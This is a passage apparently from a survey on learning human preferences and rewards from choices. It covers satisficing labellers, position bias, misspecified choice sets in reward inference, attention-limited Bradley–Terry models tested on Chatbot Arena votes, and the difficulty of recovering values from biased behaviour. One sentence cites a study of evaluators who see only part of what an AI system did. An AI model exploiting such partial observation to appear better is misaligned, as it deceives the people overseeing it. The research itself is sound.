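Caplin and colleagues recorded students' provisional choices and found that about 53% of the students tended to search from top to bottom. These students were significantly less likely to find the best amount when it was lower on the screen. In a separate experiment with 21 students, many also examined easy sums before hard ones.

If someone searches strictly from the top, an observer can infer that she examined every amount above her current selection, and can test whether her selection is worth at least as much as each of them. Top-down searchers' selections passed this test in about 92% of cases for the simpler sums and about 58% for the harder ones. Caplin and colleagues suggest that students facing the harder sums skipped some amounts or didn't fully work them out. If so, an observer who knows the search order can still be wrong to conclude that a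 passed-over option is below the person's threshold.

Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes while they chose under time pressure. People were good at picking the best of the options they saw, but they looked at some parts of the display more often than others, and this biased their choices. Their stopping rule combined features of satisficing and optimal search.

### Thresholds that depend on the menu

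People who search optimally stop once they find an option good enough that the expected gain from examining another isn't worth the effort. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the menu, because each unexamined option offers the same chance of an improvement. The students' thresholds fell when options became harder to evaluate, as they should under optimal search, but they also rose as menus grew.

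Given the prizes in this experiment, working out one more sum would gain a student holding t dollars about 4e^(−t/4) dollars on average. In the ordinary version, the estimated thresholds for the simpler sums were $10.05 on menus of ten and $16.38 on menus of forty. If students cared only about their average winnings, these thresholds would be optimal if each sum cost them about 32 cents of effort on the smaller menus but less than 7 cents on the larger ones. The sums were equally hard on both, so optimal search is a poor explanation. Caplin and colleagues suggest that students may have brought a habit from everyday life, where looking through a large menu also teaches people what is available.

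A threshold that rises with the number of options can make a satisficer inconsistent. Suppose the woman's threshold is 5 when the canteen has two dishes and 7 when it has four. She takes a from {a, b}, but from all four dishes she rejects a and takes b. Her choices violate WARP, and P* no longer includes the mistaken comparison of a over b.

Christopher Tyson studied thresholds that fall as menus grow. As Caplin and Dean describe his model, the observer sees every option that reaches the threshold, not just the one the person takes. Suppose the threshold is 8.5 for {b, d} and 5 for all four dishes. The woman accepts only b from the pair, but a, b and d from the larger menu. R ties b and d, whereas P correctly ranks b above d. In this model every comparison in P is correct, because it ranks an option that reached a menu's threshold above one on the same menu that did not.

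P gave wrong comparisons in the earlier example because the observer saw only the dish she took and counted b and d as rejected, although she had never examined them. So for a satisficer, strict comparisons are reliable if the observer knows everything she finds acceptable on each menu, but not if he sees only the dish she picks.

Thresholds can also change during a search. Giarlotta and Petralia note that in Simon's account, a house seller may raise his minimum price after several offers that almost reach it and lower it after a run of poor ones. The same option may then be acceptable late in the search but not at the start, or the reverse.

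### Order effects in judging and labelling

The first option doesn't always have the advantage. Rubinstein and Salant cite studies of figure skating, synchronised swimming, the Eurovision Song Contest and a music competition in which the last few contestants did better because judges gave higher marks as the event went on. In one experiment, people saw ten products and, after each new one, either kept their current favourite or replaced it. Among those who then bought their favourite, about 14% bought the first product and 18% the second. Each would have got 10% if position made no difference.

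Some people sample a list without going through it in order. Rubinstein and Salant asked 131 students to imagine editing a law journal, with time to read only three of seven submitted papers. About 39% chose the first three and 19% chose the first, middle and last. Overall, 79% would read the first paper but only 14% the fifth. If the fifth paper is the best, adding two more at the end of the list could improve its chances of being read by moving it to the middle. Those extra papers couldn't make a satisficer who starts at the top more likely to reach it.

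A labeller comparing two chatbot answers may also stop reading early. Suppose she reads the left-hand answer first and accepts it if it is good enough, and otherwise reads both and picks the better one. If each answer has an 80% chance of being good enough, independently of the other, she skips the right-hand answer in 80% of comparisons. In the other 20%, she picks the right-hand answer nine times out of ten on average. She therefore picks the left-hand answer in 82% of comparisons, even when both sets of answers are equally good.

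A developer who always shows a new model's answers on the left would think the model had improved a lot. Swapping sides at random removes this bias, but the labeller still compares the two answers in only one case in five. Her choices can't show which of two good answers she prefers.

If the developer knows that she reads the left answer first, he can learn more when she picks the right answer than when she picks the left. She picks the right answer only after rejecting the left one, so she must think the right one is better. But of every 82 times she picks the left answer, she has read both answers only twice.

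The experiment with sums suggests caution, because people often passed over good amounts that were hard to work out. A labeller may similarly skim the left-hand answer, miss its strengths and move on to the right-hand one. Or she may read the right-hand answer first, or favour whichever she read last. A developer can check for a position effect by showing the same pairs in both orders and counting how often each side wins. To learn what she compared, he could record her provisional picks, since a switch would show which answer she preferred after looking at both.

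## How far does a learned reward go wrong when the menu or the attention is misjudged?

If a labeller accepts the left-hand answer without reading the other, she has chosen from a menu of one, but the developer's data record a menu of two. The reward model is then trained as if she had compared both answers. Every method of fitting rewards assumes something about which options people chose from and how closely they looked. When that assumption is wrong, the effect ranges from no error to a learned reward that is the reverse of the true one.

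### Five kinds of wrong menu

A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice a cheaper, duller packet with more peanuts. If a robot's designers assume that she saw both, the robot will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Even the weak reading of her purchase, that she finds the flashy packet at least as good as the dull one, is false.

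Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use this example to introduce a classification of such errors. If the person picks something that isn't on the assumed menu, the mistake is obvious and the robot can fall back on some safe behaviour. The classification therefore covers only cases in which her pick is on both the actual and the assumed menu. The assumed menu may leave out options she had, add options she didn't have, or do both. The best option across the two menus may be one she had or one she lacked. These distinctions give five classes rather than six, because an assumed menu that only leaves options out contains nothing she lacked.

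Freedman and colleagues tested each class in simulation. A robot must cross a 20 × 20 grid from the top left corner to a goal at the bottom right, and some squares contain lava. Its reward depends on the lava it touches, the time it takes and whether it reaches the goal. The robot knows the weight on the goal and infers the other two weights from the path that a simulated person picks, which is always the best one on her menu. For each class, they drew six pairs of menus on each of four grids. The robot interprets the pick by Luce's rule, once with the actual menu and once with the assumed one. Regret is the reward it loses by acting on the second interpretation instead of the first, and it is negative if the wrong menu happens to lead to better behaviour.

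| Class | Error in the assumed menu | Best option | Average regret | Usual effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves options out | On both menus | 0.04 | Too high |
| A2 | Adds options | On both menus | −0.04 | Too low |
| A3 | Does both | On both menus | −0.001 | Too high |
| B2 | Adds options | Only on the assumed menu | 0.23 | Too low |
| B3 | Does both | Only on the assumed menu | 2.06 | Varies |

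The median regret was zero in every class, which suggests that a wrong menu usually changed the robot's beliefs too little to change its path. But in class B3 regret reached 24.7, compared with at most 1.6 in B2 and 1.2 in A3.

The worst failures occur when the person's pick is the worst path on the assumed menu. Suppose she has only two paths, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the assumed menu contains her pick and several shorter, safer paths, but not the path she turned down, every comparison suggests that she likes lava and long journeys. These comparisons are all false, and the one she actually made is missing. This can't happen in A3, where she picks the best path on either menu, or in B2, where the assumed menu still contains the path she turned down.

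Freedman and colleagues also tried a more realistic error on a fifth grid. Their simulated person considers only paths that end at the goal, since the word "goal" suggests an end point to her. The robot's menu differs only by including one more path, which avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. Because she doesn't consider that path, the best she can show is a long route through lava. The robot infers a badly wrong reward from that route, with a regret of 0.666.

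Classes A1 and A2 cancel out because swapping the assumed and actual menus turns a case where the assumed menu leaves options out into one where it adds them. The person makes the same pick after the swap, because the best option is on both menus. The robot also forms the same two interpretations, but the one that was wrong is now right, so the regret changes sign. If every case is as likely as its swapped version, the average regret is zero. That balance may not hold in a real shop, where an observer who assumes that people see the whole shelf always errs in the same direction.

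### Should the assumed menu be too large or too small?

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed menu, because this makes B3 less likely and A2 more likely. Their average regrets only weakly support this advice. Assuming too large a menu leads to A2 if the person had the best option, but to B2 if she didn't. B2 has a higher average regret than A1, where the assumed menu is simply too small. With 24 widely spread results per class, differences this small may be due to chance. They also drew most of their menus at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

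Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. In their example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright, but she isn't skilled enough to keep the cup level. If the assumed menu contains every movement the arm can make, including many that spill less, the robot infers that she wants to spill coffee. If the menu contains only her movement and clumsier ones, it infers that she wants the cup upright.

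They compare the worst cases when the robot learns from a person who always picks the best movement she can manage and is never indifferent. If the robot assumes too large a menu, it can become certain of a wrong reward. If it assumes too small a menu, at worst it learns nothing, because a menu containing only her pick is compatible with every reward.

This argument also applies to R and P. If the assumed menu only leaves options out, she could have taken any other option on it but didn't, so the observer's comparisons are true on either reading. If it adds options she didn't have, the comparisons can be false on either reading. For the labeller who reads the left-hand answer first, following this advice means learning only from her right-hand picks.

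The two papers also disagree about confidence. In the grid simulations, adding options usually made the robot less confident than it should have been, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey prove that it makes a robot at least as confident. Their proof assumes that people never err, so each additional option can only rule out more rewards. When choices are noisy, an additional option can lower confidence. Suppose an observer thinks the woman in the canteen is equally likely to prefer warm or fresh food. She takes soup over salad 90% of the time if she prefers warm food, and 10% of the time if she prefers fresh. When she takes soup, he becomes 90% confident that she prefers warm food. If he wrongly assumes that the counter also had a stew, which she would value exactly as much as soup, his confidence rises only to 84%, because someone who prefers warm food might well have taken the stew. Jonnavittula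 and Losey found overconfidence in their own simulations with noisy choices too, so the direction depends on which options the observer adds.

People try to demonstrate a task well, so a robot can't learn the menu just by waiting for them to show everything they can do. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that a fairly reliable person who can either tilt a cup or flip it over has at most a 29% chance of flipping it even once in 50 demonstrations. Their method generates alternatives by slightly disturbing the person's movement, using fewer joystick commands, or changing the commands less often. When ten students taught a robot arm three tasks, this method estimated the intended reward more accurately than allowing every movement or adding disturbances alone. The joystick or the arm prevented the students from doing any of the tasks properly, so the study tested the case where a small menu should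 help most.

Later methods combine elements of both approaches. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) also compares each demonstration with slightly altered versions of it. But when a person ranks the robot's movements, it assumes only that each one is better than those ranked below it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) asks people for more demonstrations in which they attend to particular features, and assumes different levels of attention for the first demonstrations and the later ones.

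The benefit of such refinements is hard to predict. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of a person can cause a large error in the learned reward. In its experiments, however, the reward error consistently fell as the model came closer to people's actual behaviour.

### Attention that varies between pairs

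A person can look at both options and still miss the difference that matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, represents this by changing the formula for the log-odds of picking x over y:

w(x, y) = η + β(r\*(x) − r\*(y)).

Here r\* is the reward the person would assign after taking in all the relevant information. The attention multiplier β is zero if she notices none of the difference, and grows as the difference becomes easier to see. The default η covers anything that favours one option regardless of its reward, such as its position or format. Jeon and colleagues' β also multiplies rewards, but Xing's can differ from one pair to the next. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) likewise adjusts β for each item of feedback, whereas earlier methods tied it to factors such as the type of feedback or the labeller's expertise.

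The formula comes from the theory of rational inattention, in which a person acquires information about her options at a cost, and β is one divided by that cost. Xing uses this theory as motivation and doesn't derive the overall vote frequencies from it.

Under this model, labellers may split evenly between two answers because the answers are equally good or because one contains a serious but well-hidden error. The Bradley–Terry model gives the two answers equal rewards in both cases. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies a related problem, in which evaluators see only part of what an AI system did. Its results on recovering the reward require the learner to know what the evaluators believe about the part they don't see.

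If every pair gets the same attention and there are no defaults, the fitted rewards are the true ones multiplied by β. If attention varies, the log-odds usually violate the cycle-sum condition, so the fitted rewards cannot match all of them exactly.

### Every majority right, but the wrong ranking

Xing shows how bad this compromise can be with three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults. The log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, for some small ε > 0. The table shows the case ε = 0.4, with the same number of votes on each pair.

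| Pair | True reward gap | Attention | Votes for the better answer | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

All three majorities are correct, yet the fitted reward ranks B above A. For small ε, the Bradley–Terry fit is close to a least-squares fit of the log-odds. With C's reward set to 0, the least-squares rewards a and b of A and B satisfy 2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε, so a = (8/3)ε and b = (10/3)ε. For ε = 0.4, the exact Bradley–Terry fit gives a = 0.98 and b = 1.11.

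B comes out ahead because voters easily see why it is better than C but hardly notice what makes A better than either. Salad overtook soup by the same arithmetic in the earlier canteen example, because it beat the sandwich so often. Xing adds a reason to expect such numbers when the best answer's advantages are hard to see.

An observer who treats each majority as a strict preference gets the correct ranking in this example. An observer who applies R to the individual votes gets a three-way tie, because in every pair, each answer got at least one vote. Treating majorities as strict preferences also works better than the fitted reward here, because it ignores the size of the majorities, which depends on attention.

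### What more labels can and can't settle

Strict majorities are reliable in this model only if there are no defaults. Suppose 73% of people take soup over salad, so the log-odds are 1. All of these explanations fit:

| Soup's reward minus salad's | Attention | Default in favour of soup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | any | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 |

Xing proves that if defaults can take any value, every assignment of rewards fits every set of choice frequencies. The removal test can't narrow down the possibilities, because pairwise labels only cover menus of two options.

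If the observer can rule out defaults, he learns the order of the rewards but not the size of the gaps between them. Any rewards fit as long as they rank the majority's choice higher in each pair. An even split is consistent with a tie or with either order, because attention may have been zero. He can therefore infer from a majority that its choice is strictly better, but he can't infer from an even split that each option is at least as good as the other.

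Swapping the sides answers appear on can balance a default that comes from position, but not one that comes from the answers themselves. If labellers favour concise answers whatever their quality, each answer gets a fixed bonus or penalty for its length. The log-odds can then satisfy the cycle-sum condition exactly, so the fitted reward includes the bonus or penalty and the developer finds no inconsistency.

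The observer also needs more labels when attention is low, because the information in each label falls roughly with the square of attention. Suppose he knows β, there is no default, and he must tell whether x's reward is 1 higher or 1 lower than y's, with at most a 5% chance of error whichever is true. By Xing's lower bound, he needs at least 4 labels if β = 1, at least 325 if β = 0.1 and at least about 32,400 if β = 0.01. In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, a label is most informative about the reward gap when votes are evenly split, but in Xing's model labels from such a pair may be coin flips that contain no information. Choosing pairs more cleverly doesn't help unless people also pay more attention to them.

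### Votes on chatbots

Xing looked for the predicted inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two language models. The original data contain 57,477 comparisons of 64 models. After dropping ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes, Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs from 32 models.

The test splits the log-odds into a part that one score per model can reproduce and a cyclic part that no set of scores can. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds, with more weight on pairs with more votes. Chance also produces some cyclic variation, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these simulations, and only 0.8% of them would be expected to reach 4.2% (p = 0.008). One score per model therefore doesn't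 fully explain the votes.

The best-fitting scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed frequencies, and roughly 0.0013 after a correction for chance. No single cycle of three models stood out.

The result also depends on how the analyst reads ties. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for each model, much as the weak reading would, the p-value rose to 0.06, and the result became clearly non-significant when Xing also included pairs with fewer votes. Xing suggests that many uninformative labels diluted the effect. But some ties may be informative. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* found more ties on easy and objective questions, where both models may have answered correctly, so a tie may mean that the two answers were equally good.

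Even if the inconsistency is real, attention may not be the cause. The data combine the choices of many voters on many questions, and the combined choices of consistent voters can also form cycles if their rankings differ. Xing says the result fits the attention model but does not uniquely support it, and notes that the analysis covers only the pairs the website selected.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a pattern that seems to point the other way in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. The log-odds between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as large as the models' scores predict, relative to those between unrelated models. For different sizes of one model, the figure was 1.26. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. If voters struggle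 to tell similar answers apart, votes between closely related models should be closer to even than the scores predict.

Bakshi and colleagues suggest that near-copies share most of their quirks, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. This contradicts the idea that similarity lowers attention, but not Xing's formula, which allows any pair to have a high β. Ties may explain part of the effect. Voters called 44% of comparisons between versions a tie, compared with 35% between unrelated models, and dropping ties removes many of the cases where they saw no difference. When Bakshi and colleagues kept all the ties and used Davidson's model, the multiplier for versions fell to 1.21, but the multiplier for sizes hardly changed, at 1.23.

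Correcting for these effects barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The main error in the plain scores was in how often one related model beats another, with the odds about 9% too close to even. So a reversal like the one in the three-answer example is possible in principle but doesn't seem common among these models' overall scores. Bakshi and colleagues caution that Arena scores rate a model across many questions, whereas a reward model scores individual answers to a given question, so a reward model's errors could be larger or smaller.

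### Response times and gaze

To observe attention more directly, Xing turned to an experiment with known correct answers. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, trying to pick the one closer to a target angle. A given difference in angle shifted the log-odds six times as much for the most sensitive participant as for the least sensitive. If labellers differ this much and judge different pairs, attention will vary across the pairs in the pooled data.

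A single choice gave 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better, but only 0.0001 bits about how much better. Response time gave 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in its log-odds of being chosen, about as much as one step of actual quality. Xing treats this as an example of a default, but people may also look longer at a bar because they are already leaning towards it. The task tested perception, not preference, so it doesn't show that the same measurements would work for chatbot labels.

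Several methods use response times to learn rewards, usually with psychology's drift–diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary in favour of one option. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) assumes that the average speed of accumulation equals the reward gap, which gives the Bradley–Terry model if the observer ignores the times. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats faster responses as a sign of stronger preferences. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that analysts can recover response times from time stamps even in experiments not designed for this purpose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to estimate the average reward gap among labellers who disagree.

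Response times can show that two labellers who split their choices identically do so for different reasons. Suppose evidence accumulates at speed v until it reaches a boundary at distance a. The log-odds of picking the better answer are then 2av, and the average decision time is (a/v) tanh(av). A labeller with v = 0.5 and a = 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time, and so does one with v = 1 and a = 0.5. But the first takes four times as long, which reveals that the second gets clearer evidence and decides more hastily.

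Response times don't show why the evidence is clear or unclear. If v is attention multiplied by the reward gap, a hidden error slows a careful labeller down just as a small gap does. Her response times can therefore help a developer tell whether she rushed, but not whether she was slow because the answers were equally good or because she couldn't find the error. To tell these apart, he has to change what she can see, for example by pointing out the suspected error and asking her to choose again.

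## Can a model of human error recover the values behind flawed choices?

An observer who models a person's errors hopes to work out from her choices what values she would have acted on if she had made no errors. He has to infer both her values and how she turns them into choices, but he sees only the choices.

### Three explanations for the same picks

Suppose the woman in the canteen takes soup whenever it is available, and otherwise takes salad over the sandwich. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that any such behaviour has at least three explanations. Each combines a reward function with a planner, the paper's term for the rule that turns rewards into behaviour. Let u be the reward function that assigns 2 to soup, 1 to salad and 0 to the sandwich.

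| Her rewards | Her rule | Soup at least as good as salad? | Soup better than salad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | Take the dish with the highest reward | Yes | Yes |
| −u | Take the dish with the lowest reward | No | No |
| 0 for every dish | Take soup, else salad, else the sandwich, from habit | Yes | No |

All three explanations predict the same pick from every menu, so we can't tell them apart even with a full domain. Her choices satisfy WARP, and R and P both rank soup above salad above the sandwich. But that ranking is right only under the first explanation. Under the second, she always does the opposite of what would make her happy.

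A person who acts purely from habit makes the same choices whatever she values, so the habit also fits any other rewards. Every reward function is therefore compatible with every pattern of behaviour, just as every ranking fits when consideration sets can be anything. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, that whatever an observer does on her behalf without further assumptions, some reward function makes his loss at least half the worst possible loss.

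### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a reward and planner by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. They argue in two steps that this doesn't help:

1. A program for any explanation that fits can also produce the person's behaviour, by applying the planner to the rewards. A few more instructions turn that behaviour into a habit, or into a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else. These empty explanations are therefore never much longer than the shortest one.
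2. The true explanation is probably much longer, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how serious each one is. For example, the arbitrary numbers that sway how much people will pay seem to have a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. A habit can reproduce those payments without classifying any of them as errors.

The first step holds for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. The second is a conjecture that could be wrong, because if people's behaviour comes from rewards and a rule for pursuing them, a program that contains both might be the shortest way to reproduce it. Armstrong and Mindermann's best evidence against this is that people disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds. This suggests that their judgements of irrationality contain information that the behaviour does not.

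Even if the true explanation of a person's choices were among the shortest, its reverse would be too. A programmer can produce the reverse by changing the sign of the rewards and having the planner treat high rewards as low. This adds a few instructions at most, and in a language built around minimisation, the reversed version could even be shorter. Simplicity is therefore an unreliable way to tell a person's values from their opposite.

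### How far modest assumptions go

People infer each other's preferences all the time, and they often agree on what those preferences are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation. They hope that an observer who makes a few of the same assumptions can learn the rest from data. If he assumes that the woman usually does what is good for her, he can reject the second explanation in the table. If he also assumes that her picks depend on what she values, he can reject the third. But he can't tell from either assumption which of her picks are mistakes.

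*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. Suppose a cook throws out a pot of soup if she thinks there is more than a 10% chance it has spoiled, and serves it otherwise. If she is weighing the two possible mistakes, she must consider serving spoiled soup nine times as bad as wasting good soup. If every pot were obviously fresh or obviously spoiled, her decisions would reveal nothing about this trade-off. The paper proves that, with enough uncertainty, an observer can sometimes identify such a trade-off exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

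A bias can also make choices more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole regardless of which of two rewards she prefers, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers. An observer who knows she is an optimist can therefore infer her preference from her choice.

### Assuming a known bias

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) assumes that people may give in to temptation because of hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the bias.

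Suppose k = 1, a vegetarian café is worth 10 to her, and a doughnut shop one step before it is worth 6. Four steps from the shop, she values the doughnut at 6/5 = 1.2 and the café at 10/6 ≈ 1.7, so she sets out for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café only 10/2 = 5, so she goes in. A person who foresees this may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

Evans and colleagues built a program that jointly infers a person's values, beliefs, noise and strength of discounting from her walks around a small map. In one test, the person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, whereas a version without discounting inferred that she prefers doughnuts. P* would leave the two places unranked if the three walks counted as choices from one menu.

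The inference that she prefers the café assumes that temptation explains her visits to the doughnut shop. If she simply likes doughnuts and sometimes wants a change, the program has corrected a mistake she didn't make. Evans and colleagues couldn't check this, because they compared the program with human judges instead of with a person whose values they knew. Of the 50 judges, 54% thought she preferred the café, which is within the seven-point margin of error of an even split.

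Other judges saw only one walk, a detour that ended at the café, on a map where a noodle shop was closed. They explained the detour by a false belief more often than by temptation. The walker may have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed. If so, an observer whose model left out false beliefs would have mistaken the café, her second choice, for her first.

### Learning the bias from data

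An observer may not know which biases to expect. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn how a person plans, using a neural network that maps a grid and its rewards to the person's movements. They simulated 12 kinds of people, including perfect planners, short-sighted ones, overconfident ones and noisy versions of each. They used 8,000 demonstrations from each kind, on random 14 × 14 grids.

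The table shows how much of the maximum reward a robot earned when it planned with the inferred rewards. The noisy planner picks moves by Luce's rule.

| Observer's method | Average over 12 kinds | Perfect planner | Noisy planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Assume noisy planning | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
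| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near perfect planning | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Learn both together with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Without a starting point near rationality, nothing led the network to favour a maximiser over a minimiser. It still predicted behaviour well, getting 72% of perfect planners' moves right on new grids, compared with 64% for the method that started near perfect planning. Anyone choosing between the two methods by their predictions would have picked the one with useless rewards.

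On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned imperfectly. Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed near-perfect planning. For all six kinds of people without random noise, five of which had a systematic bias, this did better than the learner that started from near-perfect planning. It did worse for all six noisy kinds, and earned only 8.7% in the worst cases. In these simulations, ignoring noise did more harm than ignoring bias.

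Both successful methods assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may use different shortcuts in different areas. Suppose a labeller checks arithmetic carefully but skims history essays. A developer who estimates her error rate from sums with known answers will put too much trust in her strict preferences between the essays.

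### A model of noisy comparisons

Psychologists have studied some errors closely enough to model where they come from. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues adapted one such model to preference learning in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (2024). In their model, a person with stable values forms a noisy estimate of each option's value and a noisy impression of which option is higher on each attribute, such as price or size. She combines the two and chooses the option with the highest expected value.

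This can explain the decoy in the canteen. If the woman is unsure how good the large salad is, seeing that it beats the small one is some evidence in its favour. Her estimate of the large salad rises and may overtake her estimate of the soup, although her values haven't changed. An observer who knows this can discount the switch instead of treating it as a contradiction.

Calculating the exact choice probabilities is impractical, so De Peuter and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate them and called the result CRCS. They compared it with the Bradley–Terry model and the linear context logit (LCL), a variant in which the weight on each attribute changes with the menu's average attributes. They also combined CRCS with LCL.

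In one dataset, people had judged which of two voting districts was more compact. Small groups had also ranked larger sets of districts, and De Peuter and colleagues used these rankings as a separate check on the inferred values. A score of 1 means the inferred values put the districts in the same order as the rankings, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Model | Error in predicting new choices | Agreement with separate rankings |
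|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 3,432 | 0.162 |
| LCL | 3,305 | 0.286 |
| CRCS | 3,371 | 0.622 |
| CRCS with LCL | 3,276 | 0.525 |

CRCS predicted choices less well than LCL, but the values it inferred matched the rankings much better. If there are no ties, its score of 0.622 means that about 81% of pairs are in the same order as in the rankings, compared with 64% for LCL and 58% for Bradley–Terry. In the grid experiment, too, the model that best predicted choices was not the best at recovering values. The comparison with rankings is limited because the rankings are also human judgements, and people were asked to judge a shape rather than say what they liked.

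CRCS or its combination with LCL also predicted choices best for hotels and rental properties, but LCL did best for cars, where menus had six options. De Peuter and colleagues suspect that they had too few sets of cars to train on. CRCS also requires every menu to be the same size. They also tested it on design problems such as drainage networks, but CRCS itself simulated the users, so those tests show only that the method works if the theory is true.

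The strict inference here holds only if values are stable and errors come from noise. If the small salad made the woman realise how large a portion she wants, her switch was a considered choice, and CRCS would wrongly discount it. De Peuter and colleagues also note that applying CRCS directly to chatbot answers would ignore how labellers read and interpret them.

### Reliability, response times and process data

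Most recent work on language models makes a simpler correction by letting the labeller's reliability vary. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates reliability from the context of each comparison while it learns the reward, and puts confidence bounds on the result. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* argues against adjusting for context alone. If labellers tend to favour long answers, giving less weight to every comparison with a long answer also discounts the choices of labellers who weren't swayed by length.

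Such corrections assume that unreliable choices are closer to random. They can make the observer less confident in a choice, but they can't turn it into evidence for the other option. If labellers consistently prefer a confident wrong answer, the reward model still learns the wrong order, only with a smaller gap between the two rewards.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* infers reward gaps from response times, assuming that all labellers share one reward function. Such methods need the time a labeller spent deciding, not the total time she spent on the page. If a developer counts a minute of reading as deliberation, he will infer that she found two long answers nearly equal. Response times also can't rule out that she always picks what she likes least, since such a person could take exactly as long over each choice as someone who always picks what she likes most.

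Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at the decision process. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and decides to match Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may be in love with him and want him to win. If she estimated her chances from the cards, she thought she would win, so she wants the money. If she ignored the cards and judged by Bob's confident manner, she expected to lose, so she wants him to win. But the observer has to know what each step in her reasoning means, and those steps aren't labeled in her brain.

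### Testing for a bias by intervening

The observer can also change what happens to a person and see how she reacts. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a person who learns by trial and error which of several options is best. The observer sees her choices but not how well they turned out.

Suppose dish a is good on 90% of days and dish b on 50%. If a diner misjudges a quarter of good meals and a quarter of bad ones, a seems good to her 70% of the time and b 50%. Biechy and colleagues prove that her choices will follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased person in a canteen where a really is good 70% of the time and b 50%. If she misjudges three-quarters of good meals and of bad ones, a seems good only 30% of the time, and she comes to favour b. An observer who doesn't know the true rates can't tell her from someone who has correctly learned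 that b is better.

Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what she already believes. In the model, the more certain she is that a dish is good, the more likely she is to overlook a bad serving. She can therefore keep choosing the worse dish forever, and P* would then rank that dish first.

In Biechy and colleagues' test, the observer deliberately serves a diner a run of bad meals. An unbiased diner eventually gives up on the dish, while one with strong confirmation bias keeps taking it. If the diner was confident enough at the start, the observer can make the probability of misclassifying her as small as he likes by making the run long enough. The test can miss a bias that doesn't depend on belief. For example, a diner who sometimes overlooks good meals but always recognises bad ones reacts to the bad meals just as an unbiased diner would.

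The proof also assumes that she learns from what she perceives and chooses accordingly. Someone who takes soup from habit would keep taking it no matter how many bad servings she had, and the observer would wrongly conclude that she has confirmation bias.
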